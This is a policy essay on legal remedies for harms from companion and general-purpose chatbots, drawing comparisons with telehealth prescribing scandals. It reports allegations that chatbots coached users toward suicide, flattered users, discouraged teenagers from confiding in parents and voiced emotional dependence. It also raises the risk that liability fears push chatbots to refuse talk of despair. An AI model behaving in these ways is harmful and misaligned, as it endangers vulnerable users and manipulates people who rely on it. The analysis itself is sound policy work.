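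On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in state courts under their own consumer-protection laws (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Iowa alleged that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people towards suicide while feigning compassion. Arizona said ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from telling their parents or friends what they had told it. Consumer-protection laws generally allow injunctions, civil penalties and refunds. They cover adults, unlike most of the protections in the new companion-bot laws, and these suits accuse OpenAI of deceiving adults.

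OpenAI answered that it had built protections for teenagers and wanted rules for the entire industry, not just one company. It also said teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning or productivity. These figures don't rule out heavy use by some teenagers or use for emotional support. If one teenager in 50 talked to ChatGPT for four hours a day and the others for ten minutes, the average would still be under 15 minutes. A student who uses it for homework can also use it for comfort.

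Florida's suit seeks more drastic remedies. Its attorney general wants a court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors, and to stop the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Naming Altman could matter if the state wins, because a settlement with a company alone may leave its founder free, as Cerebral's did. But a court may hesitate to use a suit about harm to young people to supervise how a company develops AI.

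State lawsuits can produce large settlements. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add safety measures for children on Facebook and Instagram. The agreement ended a trial over social media addiction and settled claims by nearly every state. The states had begun suing in 2023, when both platforms were more than a decade old. Chatbots have reached a similar number of people much faster.

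### Garcia and the free-speech question

Families can sue without waiting for an attorney general to act. Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida in October 2024. The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as speech. If that were right, a court could hardly hold a company liable for most of what its chatbot tells people.

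Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed in May 2025. She was not prepared at that early stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech, because the defendants had not explained why words assembled by a language model should qualify. But she accepted that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech. She also ruled that Garcia could treat the app as a product in claims about its design, but not in claims about the ideas in its output.

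Product liability law is a better fit for families than criminal law was for prosecutors. A plaintiff may need to prove only that a product was defective and caused the injury, not that executives knew their conduct was wrong, which *Ruan* requires prosecutors to prove about prescribers. Causation is still difficult to prove, particularly after a suicide.

Design is also hard to separate from expression when the product is conversation. A missing age check is clearly part of the design. But according to the California Legislature, Setzer's chatbot told him it would die if it lost him. That sentence is expression, but it could result from a design decision to train or instruct chatbots to express dependence on their users. A family would usually need internal records to prove such a decision.

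In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case, along with suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, so no jury decided the question. The terms are not public. A settlement pays a grieving family without years of appeals, but the company's records may never come out in court. Judge Conway's ruling does not bind other judges, who could still decide that chatbot output is speech.

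The new state laws raise the same question. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, because states have no general power to restrict the ideas children encounter. In 2025 it let Texas require age checks on pornographic websites. New York's ban on sexual content for minors resembles the Texas law. New York's bans on flattery and on a chatbot's personal "opinions" seem more likely to be struck down, since both are lawful when they come from a person. California's rules on notifications and memory may be safer because they govern how the product works more than what it tells a child. Similar limits on what chatbots tell adults would probably be even harder to defend in court.

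### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies, once worth more than $1 billion, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, nine months after agreeing to settle the families' suits. Its remaining assets included its users' conversations, and 42 attorneys general objected to their sale, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

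Companion chats can be as revealing as a therapist's notes, but medical-privacy law generally does not cover them because the company is not a health provider. Bankruptcy law offers some protection. If a bankrupt company promised not to transfer personal data, it must honour that promise or get the court's approval to sell the data, after an independent ombudsman has had a chance to advise. Users have much less protection if the privacy policy allows their data to be transferred in a sale, as many policies do.

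In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, which still needed the court's approval. In its announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company promised that the service would continue and that users' data would move with it, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. Only children got the protection the attorneys general wanted. If the platform still had the 20 million monthly users it reported at the start of the year, the price was about $1.60 per user.

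Character.AI's price also shows the limits of large penalties. At $25,000 each, 1,280 violations of New York's law would use up $32 million, as would negligent violations affecting 6,400 children in California. A company in this position can't pay such sums, and penalties leave less money for the injured families and other creditors it owes. Cerebral, too, has so far avoided most of its fines because it could not pay them. Large penalties may deter OpenAI, but they are a weaker threat to a struggling startup that hopes to grow before anyone sues it.

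Cerebral's agreement with prosecutors would bind a buyer, but buyers in bankruptcy can usually acquire a company's assets free of most claims against it. Statutes partly solve this problem because they apply to whoever runs the chatbot. New York's law will cover Character.AI's new owner from January 1. California's law will require much less of that owner if it keeps minors off the platform. It would have to check users' ages and explain how it does so, but wouldn't need a risk assessment or an audit.

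## Which telehealth remedies survive the differences between pills and conversation?

Federal law already restricted Adderall when Done's executives went on trial, so prosecutors did not have to argue that it needed controlling. No law restricts comfort or company in that way. A bill before the Tennessee General Assembly (2026) would have made it an offence, punishable as a Class A felony like second-degree murder, to knowingly train AI to "provide emotional support, including through open-ended conversations with a user". National Law Review's *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (2026) objected that this would outlaw core features of almost every major chatbot. The version that became law in May 2026 only ordered a study of AI, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 1493* (2026).

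Chatbots also have no clinician who can refuse. Some of Cerebral's clinicians kept refusing to prescribe throughout its campaign, whereas OpenAI can change ChatGPT for every user at once. That also lets OpenAI undo a mistake quickly, as it did when it withdrew its sycophantic update.

A court can compare a stimulant prescription with what a competent psychiatrist would have done, but it has no such standard for a conversation with a companion chatbot. Malpractice law regulates therapy but does not treat companions as therapists, as Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment* explains in an account of legal scholar Clare Huntington's work. A rule that held chatbots to a therapist's standard would still have to define when therapy begins. The American Medical Association told Congress that a chatbot can move from casual talk to therapeutic guidance within one interaction, Healthcare Dive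 reports.

A pharmacist could refuse to fill a stimulant prescription, but no outside business sees a chatbot's reply before the user does.

The AMA has proposed incident reporting for chatbots, and several scholars have proposed duties of care or loyalty. Applying the other telehealth remedies to chatbots is mostly my own inference.

### Keeping owners out of clinical decisions

California bans the corporate practice of medicine, but prosecutors say Done controlled its supposedly separate medical practice anyway. Georgetown CHIR's *State Spotlight* describes the usual way around such bans as the "friendly physician" model, in which a management company installs an affiliated doctor as the nominal owner.

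Oregon tightened its ban in 2025. Management companies there may not exercise "de facto control" that affects clinical decisions or the quality of care. Oregon Legislative Assembly's *House Bill 3410* (2025) lists the decisions that count as such control. Several match what Cerebral and Done did, though the comparison in the table is this author's.

| What the company did | Decision Oregon keeps from management companies |
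|---|---|
| Done limited the length of first appointments | How long a clinician may see a patient |
| Done paid clinicians by the number of patients they prescribed for | Clinicians' pay |
| Done fired clinicians who would not take part | Hiring and dismissal |
| Cerebral set a 95% prescribing target | Clinical standards and policies |
| Cerebral invited clinicians to amend diagnostic codes | Diagnostic coding |

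Telemedicine companies without a clinic in Oregon are exempt from the law's limits on owning a practice's shares, but not from its ban on controlling the practice. Companies that existed before the law have until 2029 to comply. No state agency enforces the law, so clinicians or their practices must sue to enforce it.

In 2026 the hospital system PeaceHealth planned to replace its emergency doctors with a practice tied to ApolloMD, a staffing company. The doctors went to court, where the judge called the arrangement "a handshake and a wink", according to Private Equity Stakeholder Project's *Oregon and California put corporate medicine to the test* (2026). PeaceHealth later signed a new three-year agreement with the doctors for two of its hospitals.

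California and Vermont aimed their new laws at private equity groups and hedge funds. For example, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 351* (2025) forbids these investors to decide how many patients a doctor sees. The California law might have covered Cerebral's investors, but it fits Done poorly, because Done's founder ran the company herself and seems to have raised little outside money. A similar effort in Washington State failed in the Senate, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

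A chatbot company has no clinician's judgement to protect, so the nearest equivalent would be to give a qualified person the final say over how the chatbot handles distress and forbid managers with growth targets from overruling them. OpenAI's Model Behavior team could object to the flattering version of GPT-4o but not block it. Utah already requires licensed professionals to oversee mental health chatbots, according to *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* (2025), from the technology policy institute ITIF.

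This remedy is again vulnerable to the friendly physician, because the company would choose and pay its own expert. Brody was a real psychiatrist, so requiring credentials would not solve the problem. For general assistants, the remedy also raises a question of legitimacy, because a psychiatrist with a veto would decide how software talks to hundreds of millions of people who are not patients. It suits therapy chatbots much better, but they have the fewest users.

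### Targets, pay and test results

California's attorney general announced a settlement in May 2026 with Aspen Dental Management, which runs the business side of dental practices. If a court approves it, the settlement will restrict fees that are based on a practice's revenue or profit, and incentives tied to sales. A similar rule would stop a chatbot company from paying managers more when users return more often.

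The AMA would go further. According to Henry's *AI chatbots and mental health*, it told lawmakers that companies should not make money from chatbots used for mental health support in any way that influences care-related guidance. Taken literally, that could rule out subscriptions, since any company that depends on renewals has some reason to shape its advice.

A ban on bonuses would be easy to write but also to get round, because many employees at technology companies own shares and so gain from growth without a bonus. Cerebral's bonuses for managers were small, and its campaign relied far more on targets, phone calls and emails. Banning the targets would be harder to justify, because people also return to products that help them.

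Access to the company's tests looks more useful. Hengesbach and Winters want lawmakers to require safety testing and openness about tests and metrics. If a company released a version of its chatbot that brought more people back but also produced more signs of crisis, an auditor could ask the company to explain the choice.

Large companies have enough users to measure this. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. To detect a 10% rise in that share by the usual statistical standards, it would need about 2.4 million users in each of two groups, which together make up 0.6% of ChatGPT's weekly users. A companion app with 100,000 users could not detect such a change, so its auditor would have to rely on simulated conversations and complaints.

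### Reporting serious incidents

Drug makers must report serious adverse events to the FDA, and these reports can reveal harms too rare to show up in a clinical trial. The relatives who warned Done had no similar system to rely on. They told the company, which had little reason to pass the warning on.

The AMA wrote to three congressional caucuses on April 22, 2026, asking for mandatory reporting of serious chatbot incidents, according to Medical Economics' *AMA presses Congress for guardrails on AI chatbots* (2026). Whyte, the association's chief executive, argues in *Millions use chatbots for mental health. Accountability can’t wait* that approving a chatbot once is not enough because these systems keep changing after launch.

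Lawmakers would have to decide what counts as an incident. If every conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning counted, OpenAI alone would file about 1.2 million reports a week, too many to investigate. A workable rule might require an individual report when a company learns of a death or a hospital admission, and regular totals for everything else.

Companies would still miss most cases, because a family may never find the conversation and the company may never hear of the death. In *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) suggest changing coroners' practice so that officials learn how often chatbots are involved in suicides. They also describe an Australian code that requires a complaints system, annual compliance reports and dedicated safety staff.

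Reporting can also penalize companies that look hard for harm, because they will find more of it than companies that don't. Federal rules partly solve this for medical products by letting manufacturers report an event without admitting that the product caused it. Chatbot companies facing lawsuits would need the same assurance, and regulators would need to specify a common detection method before comparing companies' totals.

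### Staff who object

Oregon and California now restrict contracts that silence clinicians. In Oregon, a management company generally cannot enforce a confidentiality or non-disparagement agreement against a clinician who still works there. It may be able to enforce one after the clinician leaves, but not to punish a good-faith report of lawbreaking to the authorities. California protects comments about quality of care and about investors' "revenue-increasing strategies", a phrase that fits Cerebral's stimulant campaign.

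The public learned how OpenAI chose a chatbot update that flattered users largely because employees talked to reporters. Whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report lawbreaking, so protecting employees like these would mean also covering reports of harmful but legal choices. Companies could fairly object that staff disagree about every release and that test results are trade secrets. A confidential channel to a regulator would address most of these concerns.

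Speaking up is also less powerful than refusing to sign. In the Oregon dispute, all 41 doctors and physician assistants in the group pledged not to work for ApolloMD for at least 90 days, and an emergency department cannot open without them. But a chatbot keeps running when an engineer resigns. Protecting objectors would cost companies very little and give regulators information, but it would not stop a release.

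### Making executives answer for it

The GUARD Act is the most prominent federal attempt to make chatbot companies criminally liable. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30, 2026, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by his office. The bill would ban AI companions for minors and make it a crime for a company to offer chatbots that encourage suicide or expose minors to sexual content.

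For the offence involving sexually explicit conduct, prosecutors could prove either knowledge or "reckless disregard", according to *U.S. Senator Katie Britt Priorities Advanced out of Senate Judiciary Committee*, from the senator's office. Reckless disregard is easier to prove than what *Ruan* requires for prescribers. But the offence applies to companies, and Covington puts the maximum fine at $250,000 per offence, which OpenAI took in about every three minutes at its August 2026 rate of revenue.

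Threatening executives with prison would deter them more, but it could also make chatbots worse. An executive who could be jailed over a conversation has a strong reason to make the chatbot refuse to discuss despair at all.

A narrower offence would avoid much of this. The law could require a named executive to sign an accurate account of a product's safety tests, and punish a knowingly false one. A jury would then decide whether someone lied, as one did about Done's claims to insurers, rather than what a good conversation looks like.

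Executives could also face civil liability. Oregon lets clinicians who lose money because of illegal corporate control sue a management company's officers and seek punitive damages. A similar claim for injured chatbot users could still apply to a founder who moved to another company, unlike Cerebral's settlement with the FTC.

### App stores, payment firms and advertisers

Pharmacies cut off telepsychiatry firms years before any court did. An app store could similarly remove a companion app, a payment company could refuse its subscriptions, and an advertising platform could reject its ads. Each could act within days, before anyone had proved an injury.

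App stores and payment firms know much less about a chatbot than a pharmacist did about a telehealth prescription. An app store can check a chatbot's age rating and description but does not see its conversations, and payment firms see even less. Both could enforce simple conditions, such as an independent safety test or an easy way to cancel, but would have trouble judging whether a chatbot encourages delusions.

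Conflicts of interest are worse here too. Google makes Gemini and also runs an app store and an advertising business. Meta sells advertising and hosts its own companions. Either could remove a small rival for behaviour it tolerates in its own chatbot. People can also reach most chatbots through a web browser, and a banned company can return under another name, as Done did after pharmacies blocked its prescriptions.

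This remedy seems most useful against small companies that ignore regulators. Even then, the gatekeeper should publish its reasons, allow an appeal and, unless the danger is immediate, give users notice.

### Helping users before a chatbot closes

Doctors who stop treating a patient generally have to give notice and enough time to find someone else. Done's patients had no such assurance when prosecutors charged its executives. Chatbot users need this protection less often than people taking a controlled drug, but some do need it. Fraser and colleagues call users' distress over changes to GPT-4o a "secondary harm" of attempts to make the product safer.

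A duty to help users move to other services could require providers to give early notice, let users export their conversations, and list alternative services. Providers could also offer contact with a person to users who had recently shown signs of acute danger. OpenAI already does something similar during conversations by moving users in severe distress to a less emotive model, though it admits that distress is difficult to detect reliably.

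A rough estimate suggests that even a failing company might be able to afford this. If 0.15% of Character.AI's 20 million monthly users were at acute risk, about the share OpenAI found among ChatGPT's weekly users, that would be 30,000 people. Spending $100 on each would cost $3 million, compared with a winning bid of more than $32 million for the platform. The company would have to set the money aside while still solvent, because creditors would otherwise compete for it.

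Human help may also be unavailable even to people who can pay for it. Hengesbach and Winters cite an expert's estimate that the United States has one available provider for every 1,600 people with anxiety or depression. A company that withdraws a chatbot because it is dangerous should give shorter notice and try harder to reach people at risk.

### A duty of care or loyalty

Fraser and colleagues want companion chatbot companies to owe users a general duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests. They argue that dependence builds up gradually in private conversations, so a list of forbidden replies will miss much of it. They also appeal to an old legal principle that those who profit from other people's reliance on them owe something in return.

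An open-ended duty would let courts develop the missing standard of care case by case, but a company might not know what the duty required until it lost a lawsuit. Fraser and colleagues expect companies to press for precise rules. They point to Britain, which set out to create a broad duty for online platforms but ended up with a list of fairly specific rules that protect companies from liability if they comply.

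Other proposals are narrower. The duty of care that Nonnecke proposes in *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* (2026) would protect minors. In response to concerns about small companies, she notes that courts would judge what was reasonable for a firm of that size. She also argues that safety ratings led car makers to compete on safety. But car buyers can compare crash-test scores, and chatbots do not yet have a trusted equivalent. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions* (2026), the legal scholar Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero would have judges create a duty of care through product liability, letting users sue over defective designs and missing warnings.

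A duty of loyalty addresses the fault at Cerebral more directly than a duty of care, because it concerns whose interests a company put first rather than whether it took sensible precautions. Cerebral pushed for more stimulant prescriptions because patients on stimulants stayed longer, without finding out whether those patients were better off. On this author's reading, a chatbot company would breach a duty of loyalty if it chose a version because users kept coming back to it, when the company knew, or had avoided learning, that the version was worse for them.

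That test concerns a business decision, so a court would not need a standard for every reply. But it would need the company's records, so the duty would depend on auditors and on staff who are free to talk. ITIF considers North Carolina's proposed duty of loyalty too sweeping. People can indeed disagree about what serves users' interests, especially when adults have chosen the disputed features.

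### People with no other help

ITIF worries more broadly about over-regulation, and the shortage of human care makes that worry more convincing. Someone who can't afford a therapist loses real help when a chatbot disappears, even if the average benefit in trials is small. The AMA wants strict limits, but it also told Congress that well-designed tools could help people who struggle to get care.

Strict rules may drive frustrated users to providers without safeguards. Dignum, Ericson and Tucker (2025) admit this risk in *AI Chatbots Are Not Therapists. Reducing Harm Requires Regulation*, where they propose time limits, daily caps, no memory and no simulated empathy. A chatbot that could not recall a user's bereavement the next day or express sympathy would also be much less useful to the people the rules are meant to protect.

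The access argument is weak against remedies that change what a company must record or disclose. Someone having a panic attack at 2 a.m. is no worse off because an auditor has read the test results or an engineer can speak to a regulator. The argument is much stronger against felony penalties for ordinary features, removal from app stores, and bans like the one in Illinois. The cost of audits and clinical staff may still force a small company to close, so requirements could grow with the number of users and with what the company promises to treat.

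Lawmakers can also check whether a rule has cut people off from help. JCOTS's *Supplementary Report* (2026), from a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, recommends regulating design features instead of content and reviewing each law's effects after it passes. Illinois could start by finding out where people went for help after Slingshot AI withdrew Ash from the state.
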